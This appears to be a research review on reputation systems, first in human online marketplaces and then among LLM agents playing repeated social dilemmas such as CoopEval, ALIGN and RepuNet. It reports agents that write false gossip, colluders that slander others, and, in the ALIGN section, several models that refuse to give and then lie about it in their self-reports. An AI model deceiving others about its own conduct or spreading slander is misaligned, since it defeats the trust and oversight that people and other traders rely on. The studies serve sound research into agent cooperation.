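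Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels compared two ways to reduce retaliatory ratings. The first hides both ratings until both sides have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed. When RentACoder, a marketplace for programming work, switched to this system in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings dropped from 0.62 to 0.21. A drawback is that programmers received fewer ratings after the switch. The second method adds a rating that only buyers can give and that sellers cannot trace to the buyer who gave it.

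They then tested both remedies on 192 students in a laboratory market where sellers chose the quality of their goods. With open mutual ratings, the market achieved 47% of the possible gains. Adding a one-sided rating by buyers raised that share by 27%, to roughly 60%. Using hidden ratings instead raised it by 16%, which could have been chance. eBay adopted the additional buyer rating in 2007.

In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan) finds that the change improved the quality of the marketplace. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) conclude that more accurate ratings on eBay worked mainly by making existing sellers behave better, rather than by driving bad ones out.

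### Fake reviews and the price of being new

Improving the rules for honest raters doesn't stop other people from inventing ratings. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels mention several practices that eBay prohibits, including rating oneself from a second account, buying and selling feedback, and threatening a bad rating to get a favour.

Fake reviews are hard to count because good ones look real. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) therefore compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anybody could post, with those on Expedia, where only customers who had booked could. On TripAdvisor, independent hotels, which have more to gain from faking, had relatively more glowing reviews, and hotels near them had relatively more terrible ones. Luca and Zervas (2016) studied the restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter had marked as suspicious, about 16% of the total. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad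 ones were more likely to have positive reviews marked as suspicious. This finding depends on the filter being roughly right, but the pattern makes sense because a restaurant with hundreds of good reviews gains little from one more.

Language models make convincing fake reviews much easier to write, but allowing only customers to post reviews still deters some fakes because the reviewer must first pay for something, such as a hotel room. This rule is weakest where sellers can buy from themselves, since they get the purchase price back and lose only the marketplace's fee.

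Honest newcomers have the opposite problem, since they can't yet prove themselves. In the postcard experiment, the new identities had each collected between 5 and 17 positive ratings by the end, but those ratings made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay. Some of the suspicion is justified, because a new name may belong to someone who cheated under an old one, and buyers in the laboratory market lost money on average when they ordered from sellers with no record. But honest newcomers are still distrusted because of what others have done, and buyers may never find out how good some of them are.

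Finally, all of these systems depend on buyers being able to judge what they received. A postcard buyer can compare the card with its description, but a car owner often can't tell whether a repair was necessary. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter studied this problem in a separate laboratory experiment.

### What platforms added to ratings

Marketplaces have responded by doing some of the policing themselves. The most important measure is probably buyer protection, a promise to refund buyers whose goods don't arrive or don't match the description. *Reputation and Regulations* (2016) estimates that eBay's version raised total welfare in the marketplace by 2.9%. Sellers improved their quality, and more of the bad ones left eBay. The price premium for sellers with a reputation badge also fell, as one would expect, since buyers with a guarantee rely less on a seller's reputation.

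However, protection can backfire. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese marketplace similar to eBay. In their model, protection makes buyers more trusting, which can attract dishonest sellers and tempt them to cheat more, and they find evidence for this in Eachnet's transactions. The two studies may disagree because the markets and the programmes differed. Who pays for the refund probably matters a great deal. Cheating stops being profitable if the seller pays, but if the platform pays, the seller keeps the gain while buyers become less careful.

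A platform that handles payments can also hold the money until the buyer has had time to complain. Unlike a bad rating, this works even against a seller who is about to leave, because it takes away the gain from cheating on the last sale too.

Identity checks make ratings harder to fake and punishments harder to evade. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels report that on eBay's Chinese site, ratings from buyers who hadn't proved their identity did not count towards a seller's reputation. This makes it harder for sellers to praise themselves from fake accounts. Checks also make a platform's harshest penalty, removing a seller, more effective, because without them the seller can register again.

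Platforms also keep private records. eBay calculates a transaction defect rate for each seller, which buyers never see. Defects affect a seller's performance status only once they involve at least five different buyers (four for the top badge), and eBay considers whether a buyer habitually opens cases or leaves low ratings. A single hostile customer therefore can't do much harm. The platform can use this record to penalize sellers directly, without relying on other buyers to avoid them.

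### What people bring that software may not

Human reputation systems work partly because of conditions that nobody designed. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the time and skill needed to become an eBay seller may discourage dishonest people from starting, and that skilled cheats may earn more elsewhere. This barrier could be much lower for LLM agents, because an operator with one competent selling agent can copy it. Adding a hundred sellers would then take little additional skill and perhaps only a hundred registrations.

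A human seller who takes money and ships nothing also risks prosecution or a lawsuit. Courts aren't always necessary. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels cite Vietnam after its market reforms of the 1980s, where business flourished with little legal protection because traders met every day in teahouses and bars and discussed which customers were reliable. But those traders knew each other and could not easily take on a new identity. A court can't punish software, so legal pressure on an agent has to work through its principal, and that requires someone to be able to find the principal.

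Many people also dislike cheating, even when it pays. In the laboratory market without records, sellers shipped about 36% of the time, although each shipment cost them 20 cents and no future buyer would know. Some sellers in the other markets shipped even in their last round. Lei and colleagues also summarise research showing that people do cheat when they get the chance, but that how a rule is framed and enforced affects their behaviour beyond what the expected payoffs would explain. Training may make a language model similarly reluctant to cheat, but other traders can't assume that an agent is reluctant, because its operator chooses the model and writes its instructions.

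Lastly, people leave feedback without payment. About half of eBay's buyers did so in early data, and about 70% of traders in the data from 2006 and 2007. Some of this is courtesy and some is the exchange of favours described above. On eBay's Chinese site, verified buyers left feedback on 15% of their purchases and unverified buyers on only 3%. An agent will normally leave feedback only if its instructions or the marketplace's software make it do so. This might be an advantage. A marketplace could require a report after every sale and get the complete record that eBay never had, though it would still have to find out whether the reports were true.

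## Do LLM agents defect less when they can see a partner's past actions?

The most direct evidence comes from *CoopEval*, in which Tewolde and colleagues had the same models play the same games with and without seeing past actions. The agents could not message each other, so the results concern only defection.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own total points, and it used neutral labels for the moves. The agents played four games:

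- The prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier.
- A public goods game, in which three players each decide whether to put a point into a common pool. The pool grows by half and everyone gets an equal share, so a player gets back only half of the point it puts in.
- A trust game. The first player decides whether to invest $4 in the second player's business, on top of $1 already there. The business quadruples the money. The second player, without knowing what the first one chose, decides whether to share the proceeds equally or keep them.
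- The traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise both earn the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other.

### Fixed partners and new partners

In the fixed-partner condition, the same agents play each other repeatedly and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. In the new-partner conditions, each agent meets a random partner every round, and the prompt shows the agent its own last three rounds and those of its new partner. A fuller version of this record adds what the partner's earlier partners had done before, and what their partners had done before that. In all conditions, the prompt puts the chance of another round at 80%.

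These settings should make cooperation easy to sustain. Suppose agents in the prisoner's dilemma refuse to cooperate with anyone whose last three rounds include a defection. Cheating then gains one point now and loses one point in each of the next three rounds that take place, which is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points on average. Tewolde and colleagues prove something more general. If an outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the one-shot game, then a fixed partner or the fuller record can sustain that outcome, provided further rounds are likely enough. (The guarantee is weaker for the simple record, and also for a window of only a few rounds.)

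Their theorem also covers two mechanisms that don't rely on a record. One is mediation, in which an agent can let a mediator choose its move by a rule everyone knows. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of the one who delegates if only one does. If the partner delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by choosing its own move.

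A contract sets payments that depend on players' moves. Suppose whenever a player cooperates, the other player must pay it 2 points. An agent with a cooperating partner then gets 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. With a defecting partner, it gets 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is the better move in both cases. In the experiment, the agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them, and a contract took effect only if everyone signed.

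The table gives average earnings on a scale where 0 is what players earn if they all defect and 1 is what they earn if they all cooperate.

| | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods game | Traveler's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Fixed partner | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| New partners, simple record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
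| New partners, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

Without any mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, and only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Agents did better when they could see a stranger's record, but they missed about two thirds of the possible gains. The results follow the same order as those from the human laboratory market of Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, where records helped strangers trade and having a fixed partner helped more.

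The scores mean different things in different games. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score is the share of cooperative moves, with later rounds counting for less. The simple record therefore raised cooperation from 10% to 41% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 3% to 17% in the public goods game. In the trust game, the score depends only on the first player, because an investment brings the pair $20 in total whether or not the second player shares it. The score of 0.67 shows that agents were fairly willing to trust strangers who had a record, but it doesn't measure how often those strangers kept the money. The record made no difference in the traveler's dilemma, where the pair's average earnings equal the lower of the two prices, so one undercutter is enough to lower the score.

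Mediation and contracts probably did better because they change what an agent earns in the current round, so the agent doesn't have to guess how future strangers will react. Agents still need some skill to use them. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with mediation, partly because it often failed to delegate. Unlike reputation, mediation and contracts also require an authority to carry out the mediator's rule or enforce the payments.

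### When better-scoring models spread

Principals are unlikely to keep using a model that earns little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increasing the share of those that earned more against the current mix. With fixed partners, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.99. Models that reciprocate do well with each other, while a model that defects against them soon gets only the payoff for mutual defection, so it becomes rarer. With no mechanism, the same process lowered the score from 0.07 to 0.02 by driving out the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o.

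The agents don't learn in this simulation, which reuses the payoffs from the original matches and changes only how common each model is. It also includes no new models built to exploit the others, so the 0.99 may be optimistic for an open marketplace.

Tewolde and colleagues did not run this test for reputation, because it needs a payoff for every pairing of models. When partners change each round, what two agents earn together also depends on how each has played with everyone else, and those records would be different in a different mix of models. Selection might raise the 0.32 a lot or not at all, so comparing it with the 0.99 isn't fair.

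### Results that conflict with theory

Tewolde and colleagues found that in the prisoner's dilemma with the simple record, cooperation fell as the game became more likely to continue, from 54% at a continuation probability of 0.7 to 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9. This is the opposite of the expected effect, since a longer future should make a record more effective. With the fuller record, cooperation showed no steady trend (47%, 36% and 41%), and with fixed partners, the continuation probability made little difference.

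Part of the effect may come from the scoring. Every game lasted exactly 15 rounds, regardless of the chance of another round stated in the prompt, and the researchers used that chance to give later rounds less weight. The first three rounds make up 66% of the score when the stated chance is 0.7, but only 34% when it is 0.9. If agents start by cooperating and then stop, the same behaviour gets a higher score at 0.7.

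Chance may also play a part, since the researchers ran each condition only three times. With the simple record, Claude's average payoff was 1.20 at 0.7, 1.54 at 0.8 and 1.16 at 0.9, which looks more like noise than a response to the length of the game. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that the results for individual conditions may not be statistically significant, and they rely on the aggregated results.

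Surprisingly, agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. They could tell good records from bad ones, since they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. But if agents really treat a partner with no history better than one with a good record, honest agents gain little from building a reputation, and any agent with a history would benefit from opening a new account.

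However, that comparison is flawed because all partners have a blank record in the first round and none do afterwards, so it also compares the first round with later ones. By the later rounds, many agents had met a defector, and the prompt showed them that experience next to the new partner's record. Human buyers in Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels's market reacted in much the same way, giving less credit to a good seller after someone else had cheated them.

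The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons agents gave for their moves. With new partners, agents mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions or strategy in 58% of decisions. They occasionally reasoned about repaying a partner in kind when partners were fixed, but never when partners were new.

Another odd result is that the fuller record did worse than the simple one, even though it has the stronger theoretical guarantee. This may be because of its format, a nested list in which each past round leads to a further list of what that opponent had done earlier. To use it properly, an agent has to work out which defections were deserved from a long list of numbered agents and moves. Zhu and colleagues had more success with gossip, in which agents can state that judgement directly.

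### How much an agent should remember

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether long histories cause problems in *The Memory Curse*. Seven open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B, played copies of themselves in four social dilemmas. They kept the same partners for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, so this experiment does have a comparison group without memory.

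In the prisoner's dilemma, the seven models' cooperation rates ranged from 3% to 82% when they saw no past rounds, and all reached at least 99% when they saw only the last one. Seeing more than a few rounds often reduced cooperation, which declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above.

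The decline in cooperation came mainly from what the history contained. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 rounds in the trust game prompt with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially. With a long history, agents can still see an old defection and all the retaliation that followed, and they keep reacting to it. Reasoning often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 visible rounds cooperated 100% of the time when it answered immediately and 7% when it reasoned first.

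This may help explain why the fuller record did badly in *CoopEval*. It doesn't explain the gap between fixed partners and strangers with a simple record, because both conditions use a three-round window, which was short enough to help in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

A lasting relationship doesn't always help either. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, placed Llama 4 agents in networks where each one chose a single move against all its neighbours and saw what they had done in the previous round. Agents that kept the same neighbours cooperated more than agents whose neighbours were reshuffled every round on one network (29% against 24%), but less on another (31% against 36%). An agent in this game can't punish one neighbour without punishing the rest, but that can't fully explain the results, because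 people playing under the same rule cooperated more with fixed neighbours on both networks.

### Forgiveness, known endings and instructions

Earlier experiments showed that models differ greatly in how they react to defection. In *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025), three models played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were slow to retaliate when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated.

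GPT-4 was much less forgiving in the finitely repeated games of *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), once the other agent defected, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the other agent went back to cooperating. Both experiments varied the opponent but kept its past actions visible, so they show how agents use a history but not what they would do without one.

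Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, told Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B what had happened in the previous round and asked for the next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. All five kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. If the partner had defected when the model cooperated, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o always defected next, while Llama cooperated 13 times out of 50. Seeing one defection was therefore enough to switch most of these models from consistent cooperation to consistent defection.

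Pal and colleagues also varied the chance that the game would end after each round, from 1% to 50%. This did not affect how often Claude and Llama cooperated, but Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated somewhat less as the chance rose, as theory suggests they should. With the study's payoffs (5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection), grim trigger works whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%, so every setting they tested could support cooperation. The same is true of *CoopEval*, so neither study covers the range where, in theory, cooperation should break down.

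When Pal and colleagues announced that a game would last exactly ten rounds, every model cooperated in all ten except GPT-5, which defected only in the last. Reputation can't explain cooperation in a known last round, so some of the cooperation in these experiments is a default. The default varies a lot between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the full history visible, and their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

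The default is also easy to change. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o began defecting almost always, even though they could still see the partner's last move. A principal could easily give its trading agent such an instruction. *CoopEval* gives agents a similar instruction, yet its fixed partners cooperated 77% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. This may be because its prompt also warns agents that others will see their moves in future rounds and may react to them.

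*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) separately tested a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total across rounds. Without it, the reasoning models often calculated the expected payoff of a single round and concluded that they should defect. Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous opponents than with exploitative ones without the reminder, and 80 points more with it. The reminder did not help Llama-3.1-8B tell the two kinds of opponent apart.

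In another part of the study, five agents running on the same model played ten-round matches against each other. They could see the moves in the current match and overall totals from earlier ones, but they could not identify their partners or see any individual agent's record from earlier matches. In some groups, the researchers instructed two of the five to always cooperate. The remaining agents then cooperated more if they ran on reasoning models and less if they ran on ordinary instruction-tuned models. Cooperation can therefore spread among some agents even when none of them can build a reputation.

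### Being watched

A record may also change the behaviour of the agent it describes. Jung and colleagues tested this in single rounds against a stranger with a public score, using three small reasoning models and two instruction-tuned ones. Telling agents that their choice would go on their own public record, instead of promising anonymity, raised cooperation by 12 percentage points in the reasoning models and 4 points in the instruction-tuned ones. The stranger's score had a much larger effect. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the instruction-tuned models 37 points more.

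So these agents gave far more weight to a stranger's reputation than to their own, which would make a public record a weaker deterrent. However, the experiment never ran a later round, so it measures only how agents respond to the announcement. Agents that had lost business because of a bad record might have been more careful.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied visibility over a longer period in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*. Groups of ten played a ten-round public goods game, with agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Agents saw only the group's average contribution in the anonymous condition, and each member's contribution in the public condition. Some groups contained one or two simple bots that always contributed everything.

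In anonymous groups without bots, agents first contributed about 55% of their wealth, and the share then fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Making contributions public offset this decline almost exactly. Reputation may explain the effect, but public contributions also give agents examples to copy. Bots included only to set an example had a similar effect.

To check whether cooperation lasted, the researchers had each agent play one more round with nine strangers, no contribution history and no bots. Gemini remained generous, DeepSeek invested about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 invested very little. An agent's underlying model predicted its choice better than the kind of group it came from did. The exception was GPT-4.1, which invested more if it had been in a group with both public contributions and two bots.

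Hu and colleagues conclude that most agents adapted to their surroundings without adopting a norm of cooperation. This seems right for GPT-4.1, but it doesn't mean visibility failed, because an agent has no reputational reason to contribute in a final round among strangers. The test removed the audience, familiar partners, history and future rounds all at once, so it can't show which of them had kept GPT-4.1 contributing.

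## Does gossip sustain cooperation between agents that rarely meet again?

In *CoopEval*, showing agents a stranger's past moves only partly restored cooperation. Gossip could do better, because an agent that reports a refusal to help can also say whether the refusal was fair. Zhu and colleagues tested gossip with ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), mainly in the donation game, where a donor who helps loses 1 point and the recipient gains 5.

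### One round of ALIGN

Nine agents, all running on the same model, play 36 rounds. Nine agents can form exactly 36 pairs, so each pair meets once, and each agent is the donor four times. A round has four steps:

1. The software pairs two agents at random and makes one of them the donor.
2. The donor reads the public log of all earlier gossip and its own notes, then gives or refuses.
3. The recipient, the only other agent that sees the choice, picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a short message about the donor.
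4. The message goes into the log permanently, and both agents add a reflection on their strategy to their private notes.

The prompt describes each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and tells it to maximise its own total payoff. In the group without gossip, the prompt tells donors that others will not observe their choice. In the group with gossip, it says that the recipient's message will stay visible and may affect how others treat them. The comparison therefore tests gossip together with a reminder that reputation matters.

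### Cooperation with and without gossip

The researchers ran eight models five times in each condition. In the "infinite" game, they told the models in the prompt that rounds would continue indefinitely, although the software stopped after 36. The table shows how often donors gave. The researchers class the first four models as reasoning models, and the other four are chat models.

| | Infinite, no gossip, discount factor 0.99 | Infinite, gossip, 0.99 | Infinite, gossip, 0.5 | Infinite, gossip, 0.1 | Known last round, gossip |
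|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 1% | 24% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% | 0% |

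At a discount factor of 0.99, gossip raised cooperation in all eight models, usually by a lot. The weaker models' results varied widely between runs. Qwen3-235B averaged 69%, with a standard error of 24 percentage points. With five runs, an error that large is possible only if donors gave almost every time in some runs and hardly ever in others.

When the final round was common knowledge, the reasoning models almost never gave, as theory predicts. GPT-4o mini still gave 96% of the time, compared with 23% in the same game without gossip. Gossip clearly increased its giving, but rational reputation-building can't explain the increase.

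Varying the discount factor δ provides a stricter test, because an agent can gain from giving only if δ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here. Unlike *CoopEval*, ALIGN uses discount factors on both sides of this threshold. When δ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner went from never giving to giving 80% of the time, and o4-mini went from 1% to 97%. In one justification at 0.5, the DeepSeek agent put the value of cooperating at about 2 points, and the formula (δb − c)/(1 − δ²) gives exactly 2. The other models followed the theory less closely. Kimi-K2 gave half the time at 0.1, where giving loses points, and Llama 4 Maverick gave less at 0.5 than at 0.1.

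The main prompt also gave agents a hint from game theory, which was to check whether departing from their plan in a single round would benefit them. Without the hint, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini both gave 100% of the time, but Kimi-K2 fell from 73% to 46% and Llama from 94% to 58%, while Gemini rose from 60% to 91%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the hint doesn't drive cooperation, which seems right for the best models but doubtful for the others.

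Gossip worked less reliably in other games. In a prisoner's dilemma with five agents, where both players choose at once, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner again cooperated 100% of the time with gossip, but Qwen3-235B cooperated 49% of the time, Gemini 23% and Llama 17%. In an investment game, Kimi-K2 invested nothing with or without gossip.

### Slander, collusion and boasting

Agents sometimes wrote false gossip without being told to. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused. In another, Qwen3-235B accused a generous donor of defecting and advised others to withhold help. Both agents had seen the true choice, so these messages fit the definition of a lie, but confusion seems a more likely cause than intent to deceive because neither agent had anything to gain. The cooperation rates in the table include the effect of such messages.

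Zhu and colleagues then introduced agents designed to exploit the others. One always refused to give and never wrote gossip. The regular agents gave to it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated, so gossip limited the damage but couldn't protect the exploiter's first victims.

This agent stayed silent, which made the test easier, because a cheating agent that complained about every refusal could damage the reputations of the agents that punished it.

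In another test that came closer to this, two colluders always refused to give, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Agents could compare the public messages with their own experience, and a slandered agent knew that at least one accusation was false.

The attack was fairly crude, however. Colluders that never give are easy to identify, and if the usual rules applied, these two met only once and had little chance to praise each other. Colluders that treated most partners well and slandered only a competitor would be harder to catch. In a marketplace, they could also trade with each other as often as they liked.

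The most worrying result came when donors could also report their own choices. Five of the eight models still gave at least 71% of the time, and their self-reports were true in at least 88% of rounds. But Llama's cooperation fell from 94% to 15%, Kimi-K2's from 73% to 22% and Qwen3-235B's from 69% to zero. These models often lied about their refusals. Qwen donors claimed to have given in 64% of rounds, although they never gave. One of them reasoned that with no track record to go on, others wouldn't know which of two conflicting reports to believe. Refusing and lying about it didn't even serve the donors' own interests, because when every donor refused, they all earned nothing.

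The paper correctly concludes that ALIGN still promotes cooperation in most models, but letting agents describe their own conduct destroyed cooperation in three of the eight. Sellers in real markets also routinely describe themselves. The experiment has no comparison group in which donors report on themselves without gossip from recipients, so it can't show whether gossip makes donors more honest.

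### Is one bit enough?

Zhu and colleagues replaced each message with a 0 or a 1 to see how much the wording matters. When the prompt didn't explain what the digits meant, o4-mini gave 20% of the time and Kimi-K2 3%. When all the agents knew that 1 was a positive signal and 0 a warning, o4-mini gave 99% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner 100%. With that explanation, a single digit worked as well as a written message for these two models.

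Four weaker models gave less often with the agreed bit than with words. Llama gave 81% of the time with the bit and 94% with words, Gemini 47% and 60%, Kimi-K2 56% and 73%, and Qwen3-235B 36% and 69%. The paper concludes that binary signals can't fully replace verbal gossip. The evidence is rather thin because the runs varied so much. Qwen's gap of 33 points, the largest of the four, is between two averages with standard errors of 24 and 14 points.

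A shared meaning made a much bigger difference for most models. Words already have one, since models learn in training what praise and criticism are and how people usually react to them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cooperation may depend on this prior knowledge. They didn't test an accurate log of moves, so their results can't show whether gossip would beat the kind of record used in *CoopEval* under equal conditions.

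### Choosing partners in RepuNet

Agents in ALIGN have to play whomever they meet. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) also let agents cut ties in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). In their system, RepuNet, an agent writes an opinion of its partner after each encounter, with a score from −1 to 1, and an estimate of how others see the agent itself. It then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact and whether to gossip about the partner to one other agent. The listener judges how credible the gossip is, partly from the gossiper's reputation, and may then revise its opinion of the partner and drop it as a contact.

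Twenty GPT-4o mini agents used RepuNet in three scenarios, with five runs of each:

- A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- A voluntary energy-saving programme, which helps the community but is inconvenient for those who join.
- An investment game, in which a trustee promises a split of the proceeds, the investor decides whether to accept, the money doubles, and the trustee keeps or breaks its promise.

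The table shows the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Opinions without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without stored opinions | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

RepuNet as a whole had a very large effect, and results in the prisoner's dilemma were similar with Qwen3 plus (10% cooperation without it, 95% with it) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (25% and 95%). But removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 points. This makes sense because agents that choose their partners can keep returning to those they trust, and so learn most of what they need from their own experience. Also, about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, so it contained few warnings. RepuNet is good evidence that it helps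 to remember partners and leave bad ones, but weak evidence that gossip helps agents that rarely meet again.

Zhu and colleagues object that this work seeds the population with altruists. The prompts describe ten of the twenty agents as altruistic and ten as self-interested. However, Ren and colleagues report that the comparison groups differed only in lacking RepuNet, and cooperation there still collapsed to 9%. The altruists alone also can't account for a cooperation rate of 93%. Even if they cooperated every time, the self-interested agents must have cooperated in at least 86% of their moves, assuming that all agents played equally often. A weaker form of the objection still holds, because reputation may need some altruists to get started and no run consisted only of self-interested agents.

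A seemingly more serious flaw is that only agents in the RepuNet group must repeatedly rate themselves and others on traits such as trustworthiness and the inclination to help. Giving these ratings might make a model more cooperative, even if no agent used them to choose partners.

### Strategies passed between generations

An earlier paper, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), tested whether agents could develop such norms by themselves. Twelve agents played a donation game in which donors could give any share of their resources and recipients received twice the amount given. Donors saw what the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what the agent receiving that donation had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies, wrote their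 own versions and joined the next game. Each run lasted ten generations and used the same model for all agents.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations became much more generous over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash populations changed little, and GPT-4o populations became less generous. In a pair of sample strategies from the first and last generations, Claude's opening donation rose from 40% to 62% of its resources, while GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%. Claude populations sustained cooperation in only three of five runs. First-generation donations averaged 50% to 54% in those three runs and 44% and 47% in the other two, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome.

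The researchers also let donors spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. This option helped Claude populations, which hardly ever used it, but Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

Shortening the record to the recipient's last donation weakened Claude's progress and eliminated Gemini's. This suggests that context about earlier partners helped, unlike in *CoopEval*, where the fuller record did worse. But every group in the study had some record, so the results can't show that reputation caused the cooperation.

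Claude might also have made strategies more generous whenever it rewrote them, regardless of which agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility, and a later study of a different task suggests it deserves attention. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the prompts of agents that solved arithmetic problems. When the market rewarded accuracy, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When prompts survived by chance alone, it still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, the second increase was not statistically significant, but it is large enough that studies of this kind need a control in which survival is random.

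ALIGN dropped the generations, added a comparison group without information about others, and replaced the central record with messages from the agents themselves. Newer models have also changed the ranking. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, simulated populations playing prisoner's dilemma strategies written by four recent models. The simulations did not include reputation. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four, whereas GPT-4o did worst in the earlier donation game. Although the games differ, the 2024 results are a poor basis for choosing a model.

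### Why gossip looks stronger than bare records

Much of the difference between ALIGN and *CoopEval* may come from the payoffs. At a discount factor of 0.99, a donor in ALIGN that refuses to give saves 1 point and risks future gains worth about 200. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, cheating gains 1 point and risks about 2. An agent in ALIGN could therefore undervalue its reputation by a factor of 100 and still have reason to cooperate.

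ALIGN also did more to make agents think about reputation, by having them reflect after each round as well as including the warning in the prompt. Without the reflections, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B stopped giving altogether, although the other six models still gave at least 97% of the time. ALIGN's agents often used their gossip to tell readers how to respond, for example by urging the community to discourage defection, while *CoopEval*'s agents had to draw their own conclusions from a list of moves.

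Gossip can also increase cooperation more when agents begin by defecting. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with fixed partners and 29% with changing ones, but a Qwen model cooperated in every round with both. Without gossip, the Qwen model in ALIGN never gave. The two experiments used different games and prompts, so marketplace operators can't assume that their agents will always cooperate or never cooperate without gossip.

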